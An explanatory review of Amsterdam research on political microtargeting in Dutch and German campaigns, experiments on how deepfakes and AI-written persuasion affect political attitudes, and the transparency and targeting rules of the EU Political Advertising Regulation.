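# Amsterdam research on political microtargeting, deepfakes and the EU's political advertising rules

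## What is political microtargeting, and what could it do to democracy?

Political microtargeting means collecting data about people and using it to show chosen groups of voters political ads tailored to them. The practice developed in American campaigns. It became notorious in 2016, when many news stories credited it with Donald Trump's election and the British vote to leave the European Union, though nobody had shown that it decided either result. Researchers knew even less about its use in continental Europe, where parties have less money and privacy law is stricter.

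Two institutes at the University of Amsterdam studied political microtargeting together. The Institute for Information Law (IViR) is part of the law faculty and has operated since 1986. The Amsterdam School of Communication Research (ASCoR), the university's communication science institute, has more than 90 senior researchers and is the largest of its kind in Europe. The lawyers studied what parties may do with voters' data, while the communication scientists interviewed campaigners, surveyed voters and ran experiments. In an early editorial, *Political micro-targeting*, Bodó, Helberger and de Vreese (2017) asked colleagues to pay more attention to law and to avoid both the hype and the moral panics about the technique.

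### From data to ad

In the dissertation *Data & Democracy* (2020), Tom Dobber, a communication scientist at ASCoR, describes political microtargeting as a process that begins with records of behaviour. Platforms such as Facebook collect data on what their users do. Data brokers also track people, and they buy, combine and clean other data sets. Parties gather their own data on the doorstep or through their websites. Somebody then searches the data for traits that distinguish some people from the rest and uses them to infer something useful. For example, a sudden interest in baby products suggests a new parent. The party groups people who share a trait, writes a message for them, and delivers it through paid ads on a platform, by post or through canvassers. Dobber gives the Dutch example of two Socialist Party ads, one calling for higher wages and the other for lower value-added tax. The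 first might suit people with jobs, and the second pensioners or people on benefits.

Ordinary targeting uses data about groups. A party that buys a page in a magazine for young professionals pays to reach many readers who will never vote for it, and it cannot address all the different concerns of the others. Microtargeting, as Dobber defines it, uses data about individuals, even if the party then sends the same message to thousands of them. The message fits only if the party has guessed correctly about the person receiving it. American research that Dobber cites found that voters punish a candidate who addresses them as members of a group they do not belong to.

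Much of what a campaign would like to know about voters is special-category data, the personal data that EU law protects most strictly. It includes political opinions, religious beliefs, ethnic origin and health. A person's explicit consent is one ground on which an organisation may use such data, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. That rule is now in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Dutch law already treated political preference as sensitive before then.

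### What the technique promises and threatens

The group's general account of the subject, *Online Political Microtargeting*, appeared in the *Utrecht Law Review* in February 2018. Its eight authors came from both institutes. Zuiderveen Borgesius, Möller and colleagues (2018) found possible benefits and risks for citizens, for parties and for public opinion.

Microtargeting might benefit citizens by reaching people who skip the news and election debates but may still use social media. An ad about the one issue that matters to such a person could give her a reason to vote. Parties might campaign more efficiently, because they need not spend money on people who never vote or have already decided against them. A new party that cannot afford television could still buy a few thousand well-targeted ad views. Public opinion might also benefit from greater variety, since a targeted campaign can cover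 dozens of themes, including some too local or specialised for the evening news, while a mass campaign has room for only a handful.

Both the hopes and the fears about microtargeting assume that the ads work. Dobber tested this in Utrecht around the municipal elections of March 2018, sending participants messages on the issue each of them cared about most. Of the 124 participants before the election, 86 answered again afterwards. They seemed to think better of the party but were no more likely to vote for it, openresearch.amsterdam reports. Dobber remarks that ads that do not work can hardly do harm, but with so few participants the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

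For citizens, the most obvious threat is to privacy. Targeting requires collecting data about what people read, buy and believe, and that data can leak. People who feel watched may also avoid looking up a party's position on a sensitive subject, which lawyers call a chilling effect. Campaigns can use what they know about a voter's fears to manipulate them, including with false information that few others will see. They can also ignore people who, based on the data, don't seem worth the money.

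Microtargeting could also threaten parties, despite the hope that it would let newcomers campaign cheaply. If good data and good analysts are expensive, rich parties will gain a further advantage. Every party also comes to depend on the companies that connect it with voters. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues warned that these intermediaries gain power and could refuse to deal with a party. Dobber and the IViR law professor Natali Helberger told Dubois (2018), in *Is political micro-targeting hijacking European democracy?*, that parties may reach a point where they cannot campaign without Facebook, while Facebook can make a profit without any particular party. An intermediary can also make competition less fair without refusing anyone. Dobber cites research from 2019 that found Facebook charged Republican advertisers more for reaching Democratic voters than for reaching Republican ones.

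The article's example about public opinion involves a politician who has many plans and a profile of each voter. Alice's profile suggests that she dislikes immigration, so she sees an ad promising to curb it. Bob seems more progressive, so his ad promises to fight discrimination against immigrants in the job market and omits the plan to admit fewer of them. Jobless people see a promise to raise monthly benefits, while taxpayers who mostly want lower taxes see a promise to limit benefits to six months. The politician has not technically lied to anyone, because one government could carry out all four promises. But if monthly benefits rise by a tenth and stop after six months, someone who is out of work for a year receives little more than half of the old total, contrary to what the ad for jobless people led them to expect.

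Politicians have always stressed different things to different audiences. According to Dobber, they were limited because a canvasser who wanted to lie had to do it to the voter's face, and because anyone with a television could check a broadcast. Targeted ads avoid both limits and can reach large numbers of voters.

Microtargeting also makes a winner's mandate less clear. Winners usually claim the right to carry out their programme because voters saw it and a majority chose it. Suppose the politician in the example wins 60 percent of the vote, a quarter of it from each of the four audiences. Then only 15 percent of voters chose the politician knowing about the six-month limit, and some of the others would have voted differently had they known. The politician has won the election, but it is much less clear that the public asked for any of the four policies, or which of them it would give up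 if they conflicted.

Something similar happened in Germany in 2021. Dark Reading's *Bundestag Bungle* recounts how the liberal party FDP showed Facebook users with "green" interests an ad for more climate protection through a state limit on CO2, while frequent travellers got an ad against state measures, restrictions on freedom and bans. The two ads are arguably compatible, since a cap on total emissions can replace bans on particular activities, but a traveller who saw only the second ad would hardly have guessed that the party wanted a cap. According to the Austrian privacy organisation noyb, the targeting came to light after a German late-night television show, *ZDF Magazin Royale*, asked its viewers to install a browser extension that logged data on the ads they saw, and to donate the results.

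### Do the fears apply in Europe?

Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues gave three reasons not to overstate the threat. European data protection law is stricter than American law. Many European countries have proportional elections, and their parties have small budgets. And voters get their news from many other sources.

Hillary Clinton's side had $1.4 billion in total for the 2016 election, while the largest Dutch party had less than €4 million, a gap of more than fifteen to one even per inhabitant. Dutch proportional representation also removes a motive for microtargeting. American campaigns concentrate their spending on a few states that could go either way, whereas the Netherlands is a single district in which every vote counts equally, so no small set of voters decides the result.

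Yet the group's own fieldwork had already weakened this argument. Six weeks before the article appeared, four Amsterdam researchers, two of whom also co-wrote it, published *Two crates of beer and 40 pizzas* (Dobber, Trilling and colleagues, 2017), a study of the Dutch election of March 2017. Between November 2016 and January 2017, they interviewed 11 campaign leaders from eight parties. They held eight conversations, averaging 53 minutes, and promised the leaders confidentiality until election day.

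Every campaign leader named cost as an obstacle, but every party used Facebook's targeting tools. Nearly all used "lookalike audiences", for which Facebook finds people who resemble those who already like a party's page. The social democratic PvdA bought a "dark post", an ad visible only to its chosen audience, to tell Groningen residents what it had achieved on gas extraction in their province. The green party GroenLinks, which had spent only €873,831 on its 2012 campaign, built a canvassing app that volunteers used to record whether residents planned to vote, for whom, and which theme mattered most to them. Its campaign leader thought such an app would normally cost about €100,000, but his programmers worked for the beer and pizza mentioned in the study's title.

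Proportional representation didn't deter the parties either. They concentrated their efforts on "key areas" where they had many supporters and turnout was low. Dobber and colleagues answered "mostly yes" to the question of whether parties can campaign in Europe as they do in North America.

That answer should be treated with some caution. The study counted all the parties as users of the technique partly because they combined results per polling station with census data. Under the distinction Dobber made three years later, this is not microtargeting, because it relies on data about neighbourhoods. The liberal party D66 shows how loose the term was. It rejected the use of voter data on principle, but its campaign leader explained how to match a street's results to the income and family make-up of its residents. Three of the 11 eligible parties also declined to take part, including the VVD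 and the PVV, which went on to finish first and second. The researchers doubted that these parties would have revealed any new obstacles or aids to targeting. They may be right, but the VVD had the largest budget, and its campaign leaders could have said the most about what a campaign can do with more money.

Germany is a better test of the budget argument. German parties had up to ten times as much money as Dutch parties but hardly used microtargeting in 2017, Dobber and Helberger told Dubois. Four years later, according to noyb, every party in the Bundestag was using it on Facebook. Budgets do not seem to have determined whether parties used microtargeting. Facebook sells its tools to anyone, and Dobber told openresearch.amsterdam that an advertiser can do a lot with a few hundred euros.

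The argument from data protection law is weaker in practice than in theory. The law did restrain some Dutch campaigners. The Socialist Party's campaign leader said that unclear rules sometimes made the party hold back, and approved of that. But Dobber and colleagues thought that campaigns could easily obtain explicit consent, a judgement based on earlier literature rather than their interviews. Parties can also approximate special-category data without asking anyone about it. The Christian party ChristenUnie aimed ads at people who liked the Facebook page of an evangelical broadcaster, which is a fair indication of their religion.

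Enforcement has been slow. In March 2023 noyb filed complaints against six German parties, arguing that they had unlawfully used people's political opinions for targeting in the 2021 election. According to noyb's *C061-06 Partei DIE LINKE*, the data protection authority found a violation by the left-wing party Die Linke and issued a reprimand on 14 October 2026, five years after the election.

The European Commission broke the rules as well. In September 2023 it advertised its proposal for a law against child sexual abuse material to Dutch-speaking users of X in the Netherlands. PPC Land's *European data watchdog finds EU Commission illegally targeted political ads on X* reports that the Commission excluded people who had interacted with terms such as "brexit" and "Marine Le Pen", or with religious terms. X showed the ads more than 600,000 times. noyb argued that only explicit consent or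 a similarly narrow ground could justify processing data on political views and religious beliefs, and the Commission had none. In December 2024 the EU's data protection supervisor ruled that the processing was unlawful. The sanction was again a reprimand.

The third reason, that voters have other sources of news, is probably the strongest, at least for the period in which the group was writing. Dutch parties used targeted ads alongside broadcast media and traditional campaigning, and Dobber and Helberger told Dubois that voters had "a more than fair chance" of receiving untargeted messages. If Alice watches a televised debate, she may well hear what the politician has promised Bob. Other news sources help less when the promise is obscure, or when the voter is one of the hard-to-reach people whom microtargeting is supposedly most useful for reaching. They also don't protect privacy, because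 a campaign collects the same data whether or not its target watches the news.

Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues outlined what lawmakers could do without violating the right to freedom of expression, but they wanted more research before lawmakers adopted firm policy. Dobber likewise wrote that scholars in the literature had mostly identified threats by reasoning about what democracy requires, and that few had checked whether those threats occur.

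### What Dutch voters thought of it

The group's main evidence about voters comes from a panel study, in which the same people answer the same questions several times. In *Spiraling downward*, Dobber, Trilling and colleagues (2019) used a panel that the research institute CentERdata draws at random from the Dutch population register. They surveyed its members in November 2016, May and June 2017, and August 2017, so the March 2017 election fell between the first two rounds. The analysis covers the 879 people who completed all three rounds.

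Two thirds of them had never heard of microtargeting before the study, and of those who said they had, only 29 percent answered three simple true-or-false questions about it correctly. They still tended to dislike it, with an average attitude in the first round of 2.55 on a scale from 1 (very unfavourable) to 7 (very favourable). Worry about privacy averaged 4.80, also on a seven-point scale. Older people viewed microtargeting more negatively than younger people, and women more negatively than men. People who had already heard of it were somewhat less negative, although the researchers had predicted the opposite.

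The researchers mainly wanted to know whether worry about privacy makes people resent targeted ads, and whether that resentment then increases the worry. They used each person's answers in one round to predict that person's answers in the next, and checked whether earlier worry helped to predict later attitude beyond what earlier attitude already predicted, and the other way round. Both effects appeared between the first and second rounds. Between the second and third, a worse attitude still led to more worry, but more worry no longer led to a clearly worse attitude. Dobber and colleagues attribute this to the shorter gap, three months instead of six, and to the absence of an election. When they checked the results with a second statistical method, they found both effects over the whole period.

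The averages don't show the downward spiral that the title implies. Attitudes averaged 2.55, then 2.72, then 2.54, ending about where they started. Privacy concern fell to 4.66 before rising to 5.27. Individuals' views could still have spiralled while the averages stayed flat, and many respondents chose the most negative answers at the outset, which left no room for decline and may have hidden part of the effect. But the study found a statistical link between two opinions, not a steady turn against targeted ads across the country.

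Dobber and colleagues also called their result the first empirical evidence that targeting has detrimental consequences for voters' attitudes and privacy concerns. The design does not quite support that, because the survey measured what people thought of microtargeting, not how many targeted ads they had received. It therefore could not show whether the ads themselves made anyone more worried; news coverage of the subject could have had the same effect. The survey also did not measure behaviour. The researchers expressly left open whether worried voters really do stop looking up a party's views, which is the chilling effect that makes the spiral important for democracy.

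## Do deepfakes change voters' views, and does targeting make them stronger?

*Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?* (Dobber, Metoui and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment, in which, unlike in a panel study, the researchers decide who sees what. In October 2019, the five Amsterdam researchers showed Dutch adults a deepfake, a video they had altered with AI so that a politician seemed to say something he never said. They wanted to know whether it would damage the politician, and whether it would do more damage among the people a microtargeting campaign would choose for it.

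### A joke about the crucifixion

The fake showed a leading politician of the Christian Democratic party CDA in a television interview. "But, as Christ would say: don't crucify me for it," he seemed to joke. The five-second joke followed an eight-second announcement. The team collected about 25 hours of public video of the politician. They trained one model to produce his voice from text and another to predict his lip movements from sound, then put the new mouth and voice into the real footage. They admitted that the mouth sometimes looked like that of a ventriloquist's dummy.

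The research company Kantar Lightspeed recruited 278 participants. About half were Christian, a deliberately higher share than the 31 percent in the Dutch population. The rest were not religious. Each person was randomly assigned to see the fake or the original five seconds of the same interview. Participants then rated the politician on nine qualities, such as honesty and competence, on a scale from 1 to 7, and his party on a scale from 0 to 10.

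Everyone who saw a deepfake saw the same one, and the researchers treated the Christians among them as the targeted group. They reasoned that a joke about the crucifixion matters more to Christians, so a campaign that wanted to hurt the CDA would send it to them.

Two theories led to opposite expectations. According to one, people pay closer attention to messages about things they care about, which makes them easier to persuade, so the deepfake should hurt the politician most among Christians. According to the other, motivated reasoning, people explain away unwelcome information to keep their existing views, so a loyal CDA voter might decide that the politician had merely misspoken. Earlier research suggested that there is a tipping point, beyond which people have too much bad news to explain away. Dobber and colleagues predicted that the deepfake would have a stronger effect on people to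 whom it was relevant, but left open how CDA supporters would react.

The deepfake lowered opinions of the politician. The averages below are on the 7-point scale, with the number of people in each group in brackets.

| Viewers | Saw the fake | Saw the original | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 4.31 (144) | 4.62 (133) | −0.31 |
| Not religious | 4.15 (73) | 4.62 (67) | −0.47 |
| Christians | about 4.49 (72) | about 4.60 (66) | −0.11 |
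| Christians who pray at least weekly | 4.57 (41) | 4.75 (40) | −0.18 |
| Past CDA voters | 4.89 (36) | 4.95 (24) | −0.06 |
| Past CDA voters who pray at least weekly | 4.72 (14) | 5.43 (10) | −0.71 |

The overall fall of 0.31 is about 0.3 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. A randomly chosen viewer of the fake would have a lower opinion of the politician than a randomly chosen viewer of the original about 58 percent of the time. The party scored 4.46 among those who saw the fake and 4.76 among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

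Contrary to the prediction about targeting, Christians as a whole showed no significant fall, but non-religious viewers did. Non-religious viewers who saw the fake also rated the populist party Forum voor Democratie higher than those who saw the original (4.27 versus 3.03). Participants rated eight parties, so one odd result may be a coincidence. Dobber and colleagues took it as a sign that anyone who tries to steer an election with a deepfake may get unintended results.

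### What 24 people can show

The researchers did find amplification among the 24 people who prayed at least once a week and had voted for the CDA in the past five years (last row of the table). Their opinion of the party was also lower after the deepfake, at 6.07 compared with 7.30. Dobber and colleagues concluded that targeting can strengthen a deepfake, but only in a much smaller group than they had expected.

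This conclusion rests on only 24 people. The fall of 0.71 points equals about 0.76 standard deviations, more than twice the effect in the whole sample, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a rise of about 0.1 to a fall of about 1.5. The data are therefore compatible with anything from no harm to harm nearly five times the whole-sample effect. The paper gives a one-sided p-value of .04, which counts only chance results in the predicted direction. The usual two-sided value is about .08, above the conventional limit of .05. The result for the party is firmer, with a two-sided value of about .03, or about .05 in a version of the test that allows for the different spread of the two groups.

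Dobber and colleagues acknowledged that they could easily miss a real effect with so few people, but argued that the small sample would be no reason to think an effect they did find was a false alarm. That is right for a single planned test. But in a group this small, only a fall of about two thirds of a point or more could have passed even the one-sided test, so any effect that passed was likely to be an overestimate. This was also not the group they had originally meant to treat as targeted. The supplement to *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?* compares viewers of the fake and the original in several groups, one at a time. The fall was not significant among people who prayed weekly or among past CDA voters, but only among people who were both.

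To show amplification, the researchers also needed to test whether the fake hurt the politician more in this group than elsewhere. Neither the paper nor the supplement reports such a test. A significant fall in one group but not in another does not establish that the groups reacted differently. A rough check using the published averages gives a fall of 0.71 among the 24 and about 0.29 among everyone else. The gap of 0.42 is about as large as its standard error, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large roughly three times in ten.

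By the same arithmetic, among the other 36 past CDA voters, who did not pray weekly, those who saw the fake rated the politician about 0.4 points higher than those who saw the original. Taking the result for the 24 at face value would mean also considering whether a joke about the crucifixion made his less devout supporters like him more, but it is more likely that both results are mostly noise.

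Dobber and colleagues suggested that motivated reasoning had protected the less devout CDA voters, and that the joke might have pushed the devout ones past their tipping point. That may be true, but the experiment did not measure how anyone reasoned. One theory predicted more harm and the other less, so almost any result among CDA voters would have fitted one of them. The researchers did measure attention, and people who prayed weekly watched the fake more closely than non-religious people did. But they watched the original just as closely, so the politician probably interested them more than the joke did.

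Despite the paper's headline result, Dobber and colleagues cautiously advised people to worry "more about deepfakes in general than about microtargeted deepfakes". Their deepfake had correctly targeted only 14 people, and they thought a malicious campaigner would do better to spread one shocking video to everybody.

### Seeing through a fake does not undo the damage

Few viewers detected the deepfake, but the scores do not really support the University of Amsterdam's (2020) press release, which said that most participants had found the video credible. Of the roughly 144 people who saw the fake, 84 rated its authenticity or credibility below the middle of the scale. When the researchers asked these 84 for their reasons, only 12 said that someone had probably manipulated the video, and many of the others complained about politicians instead. Almost three quarters of those who saw the fake had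 never heard of deepfakes.

Later Amsterdam work found the same confusion between distrust of a video and distrust of the person in it. In *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality?*, Hameleers, van der Meer and Dobber analysed written answers from 601 people who had each seen one of three fakes. Those who distrusted the plausible fake mostly thought the politician was insincere.

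Deepfakes can also damage politicians' reputations even when viewers doubt that the videos are real. *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors*, which Hameleers, van der Meer, Tulin and Dobber published in *Communication Research* in March 2026, used much larger samples than the 2019 experiment. More than 3,000 Americans and Dutch people took part over a week in 2021, according to Petrova's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (2026). In the American fake, the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the Capitol rioters. In the Dutch one, the moderate Christian Democrat Sybrand Buma appeared to give an extreme speech against immigrants. Viewers found both fakes much less believable than real speeches, but still thought worse of the politicians.

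The damage was greatest among people who had liked the politician beforehand, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that motivated reasoning protects a politician's supporters. One reason may be that opponents' ratings were already so low that they had little room to fall. Supporters may still use motivated reasoning when deciding whether a video is real. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (2025) found that people often mistook authentic videos for deepfakes when the videos showed a politician of their own party in a scandal.

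The 2019 experiment compared a fake joke with no joke, so it could not separate the effect of the video from the effect of the words. In *You Won't Believe What They Just Said!* (2022), Hameleers, van der Meer and Dobber tested this with 1,244 Dutch participants and found that a deepfake was no more persuasive than the same kind of disinformation as text. They concluded that the strong public worries about deepfakes were not completely justified.

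An Irish experiment with 443 people had a similar result. The researchers asked an undergraduate without special training to make the most convincing fakes he could with tools from the internet. *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that a video made with a paid service reduced participants' wish to vote for Simon Harris, now Ireland's deputy prime minister, by 23 percent, and an audio fake reduced it by 31 percent. Fakes of the opposition leader Mary Lou McDonald had no effect on voting intentions. Video created more false memories than text but did not consistently do more political harm.

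Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, found otherwise. In an experiment with 2,085 people, fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal substantially harmed an innocent politician, while text-only fakes did not. Traditionally edited videos did as much harm as AI videos. The difference in subject matter may explain the disagreement. A video of a scandal looks like proof in a way that a written accusation does not. With an unwelcome political opinion, it may matter less whether people read it or hear it.

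Studies also disagree about whether corrections help. In Dan's experiment, a journalistic fact-check greatly reduced the damage and in some cases removed it. In the study of deepfakes of Pelosi and Buma, fact-checks made viewers less likely to believe the fake but did not repair the politicians' reputations. Those viewers had mostly doubted the fakes from the start, so a fact-check added little to what they already suspected. Most of the damage still faded by the end of the week without any correction. Seeing the video twice increased the damage among Americans, and a successful fake in a real campaign would circulate more than once.

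*Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) found that most deepfake images reached only small audiences and came from accounts with little visibility. Highly realistic ones were rare but drew more engagement than most other political fakes.

### Do tailored messages persuade more?

None of the later deepfake experiments repeated the 2020 paper's test of whether targeting makes deepfakes more effective, so further evidence on targeting has to come from other kinds of message. The group tried to test its effect in Dobber's 2018 field experiment in Utrecht.

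For *Measuring effects of issue-based microtargeted messages on vote likelihood*, Dobber (2020) and three assistants went door to door asking residents which of six local issues mattered most to them. Days before the election, 51 of the people who completed the study received a card in the style of the social democratic PvdA about their top issue, such as "Be certain of a safe neighborhood". The cards came in white envelopes with handwritten addresses so that people would not throw them away as advertising. Another 35 people formed the control group. Dobber had also planned to test Facebook ads and cards from the liberal VVD, but the ads failed to win the platform's auction, and only 21 people in the VVD group completed the second survey.

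After the election, people who had received a PvdA card rated their likelihood of voting for the party 1.06 points higher on a 10-point scale than the control group did. Dobber adjusted this difference for earlier answers, age, gender and education. Seven recipients had voted for the party, compared with six people in the smaller control group. Dobber attributed the lack of extra votes to the choice of 16 parties, since most voters probably already had a favourite.

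Only 29 percent of the recipients remembered the card. They were more favourable to the PvdA than those who didn't remember it, which Dobber took as a hint that he had underestimated the effect. It could equally be that people who like the PvdA are more likely to notice its mail. A bigger problem is that nobody received a general PvdA card, so the experiment can suggest that a card helped, but not that tailoring it did. The cards also didn't make people care more about their top issue relative to the others. This result doesn't support the fear that microtargeting splits the public into groups with separate concerns, although one card sent to 51 people is a weak test.

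Research on AI-written messages has since made the missing comparison, using far more participants. A language model can write a different text for every voter at almost no cost, but the best evidence so far suggests that personalising the text makes it only slightly more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tested three ways of personalising a model's arguments. In the simplest, the model received the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it. In the others, the researchers also used personal details such as age, gender and party to train the model or to select its replies. Overall, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points of persuasion, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and no method added more than one point in any of the studies. The whole project, published in *Science* in December 2025, covered nearly 77,000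 British participants, according to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025).

So AI can persuade without knowing much about the person it is talking to. In the same research, prompting the model to use information made it 27 percent more persuasive than a basic prompt did, with a total effect of 10.6 points. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that in experiments in four countries, chatbots could often move opposition voters by 10 points or more. These chatbots also persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, not by psychological manipulation. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes another experiment, in which highly customised messages did no better than a single basic argument.

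Other results look much more favourable to personalisation. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites a debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues as evidence that personalisation raises the odds of persuasion by 81.2 percent. But that figure compares an AI that had personal data with a human who had none, so it combines the effect of the data with the effect of replacing a human with an AI. *Tailored Truths* (2025) cites an earlier study by Tappin and colleagues in which targeting by a few demographic traits was 70 percent more effective than sending everyone the single best message. This comparison is fairer, but a 70 percent gain can still be a small change in opinion if the best single message persuades few people. The study also tested choosing among existing messages, while the AI experiments mostly tested whether a model writes a better argument when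 given information about its reader.

All these gains depend on having the right information about the voter. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested AI-written appeals for donations, including some deliberately tailored to the wrong person. Correct personalisation raised donations in one of two studies, while wrongly personalised messages did worse than general ones in both. If the same holds for political ads, a party that guesses a voter's concerns from a few Facebook likes could easily lose more from wrong guesses than it gains from correct ones.

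## What do the EU rules require, and what did the Amsterdam researchers criticise?

Any European law on political microtargeting must respect Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. Political speech has especially strong protection, even when it is paid for. In two well-known cases, the European Court of Human Rights reached opposite conclusions about national bans on political television ads.

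In *TV Vest v Norway* (2008), the authorities had fined a local station under Norway's complete ban for showing ads for a small pensioners' party before the 2003 local elections. Norway argued that the ban kept rich groups from buying influence. The Court found a breach of Article 10. The ban was supposed to help parties like the pensioners' party, but it hurt this one because broadcasters had given it hardly any coverage and paid ads were its only way onto television.

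Five years later, in *Animal Defenders v UK* (2013), the Court upheld a similar ban by nine votes to eight. A campaign group had wanted to broadcast an ad about the treatment of primates. The judges applied a three-step test, asking how carefully Parliament and the British courts had examined the need for the ban, what abuse might follow if the state relaxed it, and how the ban affected the group, which could still use newspapers and the internet.

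The group's 2018 article, *Online Political Microtargeting*, left open which ruling would apply to a ban on targeted online ads. Such a ban could leave a small party with no affordable way to reach voters, as in Norway. But judges might defer to a parliament that had studied the problem thoroughly, as they did to the British one. Both cases also concerned broadcasting, which the judges in 2013 considered more powerful than the internet.

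The article listed policy options of varying severity: labels on ads, a central repository, disclosure of spending, spending caps, and a ban during election periods. In *The regulation of online political micro-targeting in Europe*, Dobber, Ó Fathaigh and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019) still found only general rules, such as data protection law, and none specific to microtargeting.

### What the regulation requires

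The Commission published its proposal for EU-wide rules on 25 November 2021. Ó Fathaigh (2022) reported in *Proposal for a regulation on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* that the Commission wanted them fully in place by April 2023, a year before the next European elections. Negotiations took longer. According to the European Parliament, Parliament approved the text on 27 February 2024 and the Council, which represents the national governments, did so on 11 March. The law entered into force on 9 April 2024. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2024) noted that at first only its definitions and a ban on discriminating against sponsors from other EU countries applied. The rest applied from 10 October 2025, 16 months after the European elections.

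The result was the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024), or Political Advertising Regulation. It defines political advertising to include messages by or for parties, candidates, officeholders and campaign organisations, unless these are purely private or commercial. The definition also covers messages from anyone that are "liable and designed to influence" an election, a referendum, voting behaviour or the making of laws and regulations, which includes many issue ads. The IViR lawyer Max van Drunen (2025), in *What the Political Advertising Regulation Can Do for Researchers (and Vice Versa)*, gives the example of a fossil fuel group that asks people to call their representatives and oppose a planned regulation. The definition excludes opinions expressed in a personal capacity, as well as editorial content unless a third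 party has paid for it.

Publishers must label every political ad, online or offline. The label shows who sponsored the ad, who ultimately controls the sponsor, which election or law the ad concerns, and whether personal data was used to target it. A more detailed transparency notice shows how much was spent on the ad and the campaign, whether the money came from public or private sources and from inside or outside the EU, and, where feasible, how many people saw the ad. Online ads and their notices must go into a public European repository run by the Commission. The largest platforms must make them available there from the moment of publication, and other publishers must do so within 72 hours. The records stay available for seven years after the ad last ran.

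The rules on targeting apply only online. Whoever decides how to use the data must have collected it directly from the person concerned, so a party cannot buy profiles from a data broker. The person must also have given explicit and separate consent to the use of their data for political advertising. Even with consent, nobody may use special-category data for profiling, which means evaluating people automatically on the basis of their data. The recitals, the explanatory part of the law, extend this ban to profiles that infer a person's religion or politics from other data, even if the inference is wrong. A party could therefore no longer use likes for an evangelical broadcaster to find Christian voters, as ChristenUnie did in 2017. The rules also ban targeting people known to be at least a year below voting age. Parties may still send ordinary newsletters to their members and subscribers.

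People who refuse consent must be able to use an equivalent version of the service without political ads. This protects their privacy, but it also weakens a hope from 2018 that targeted ads would reach people who avoid political news, because those people seem unlikely to consent to political advertising.

In the three months before an election, companies may sell advertising services for that election only to EU citizens, permanent residents who have the right to vote in it, and EU-based organisations not under foreign control. Member states can fine sponsors and advertising companies up to 6 percent of their annual worldwide turnover. Data protection authorities can fine breaches of the targeting rules under the GDPR, up to €20 million or 4 percent of turnover, whichever is higher.

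The EU adopted three of the options in the 2018 article: labels, a repository and disclosure of spending. It left spending caps and bans in election periods to the member states.

### Better labels, incomplete data

Two months after the proposal appeared, van Drunen, Groen-Reijman and colleagues (2022) argued in *Transparency and (no) more in the Political Advertising Regulation* that it was too vague about what disclosures to voters should look like. The draft required information to be clear, salient and unambiguous, but each platform could keep using its own design. Research had shown that people tend to overlook such disclosures, and that their wording, position and timing matter. The researchers wanted standard designs based on evidence.

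The final law largely met this criticism. It required the European Commission to set a format for labels and notices and to take scientific research into account. The Commission adopted the format on 9 July 2025. A common format makes labels easier to recognise, but voters may still not read them. Van Drunen still saw a pressing need for research into which designs work, in which media and for which groups.

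The commentary also argued that the draft confused the needs of researchers with those of voters. A voter may want a short explanation of why she sees an ad, but a researcher checking whether a party is excluding a minority needs detailed data on thousands of ads, in a format that allows comparison between platforms. The draft required machine-readable data only where technically feasible and set few rules on its format.

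The final law met this demand only in part. The repository will combine ads from large and small platforms, online newspapers and influencers in a common data structure. Researchers can also request information from companies that work behind the scenes, such as data brokers and consultants, and from parties that do their own targeting. The companies must normally answer within a month, free of charge. If they refuse, they must prove that the request is unclear, excessive or about data they do not hold.

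An investigation into targeting around the 2024 European elections illustrates why such data is useful. Van Drunen describes how researchers and the Belgian newspaper *De Tijd* found that the far-right party Vlaams Belang had systematically excluded people interested in African countries or Turkish football clubs from its ads, many of which opposed immigration. This made the people the ads were about less likely to see them.

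The new data will be less useful for showing how platforms choose an ad's audience. Advertisers often upload a list of people and ask the platform to reach them or similar people. The platform then decides who within that audience sees the ad. According to van Drunen, the law reveals little about either step. No one has a strong duty to check all the data, either. Publishers are responsible for the accuracy of spending and view figures, but mostly rely on sponsors for the rest.

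Academics can request data only as "vetted researchers", a category from the Digital Services Act, the EU's general law on online platforms. Under that act a public authority vets researchers, but the Political Advertising Regulation does not assign this task to anyone. A company could probably reject an academic's request by arguing that she does not qualify, and she would have to resubmit it or go to court. Journalists and civil society organisations can request the same data without meeting the vetting criteria, so van Drunen advises academics to work with them if necessary.

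Another exception covers micro-undertakings, businesses with about ten employees or fewer, but only if advertising is marginal to their main business. A three-person consultancy that specialises in election campaigns would still have to answer researchers' requests. Van Drunen is therefore too pessimistic when he writes that researchers cannot request most of this information from micro-undertakings.

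### Who decides which ads are political?

All these duties depend on somebody recognising an ad as political. The Commission's draft required advertising companies to ask sponsors whether their ads were political, but did not clearly require sponsors to answer truthfully. Van Drunen and colleagues feared that a false answer would only breach a contract, and that public authorities could not punish it. Under the platforms' voluntary rules, sponsors had routinely given false information about themselves, and platforms had failed to detect political ads reliably. The researchers thought platforms, which profit from the ads, should ideally monitor them systematically alongside properly funded regulators.

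The final law fixed the first problem by requiring sponsors to declare truthfully whether their ads are political and allowing authorities to fine them if they don't. But it did not create the monitoring duty. A company has to demand a correction only if a declaration is "manifestly erroneous", meaning the error is apparent from the ad, the sponsor or the context, without further investigation.

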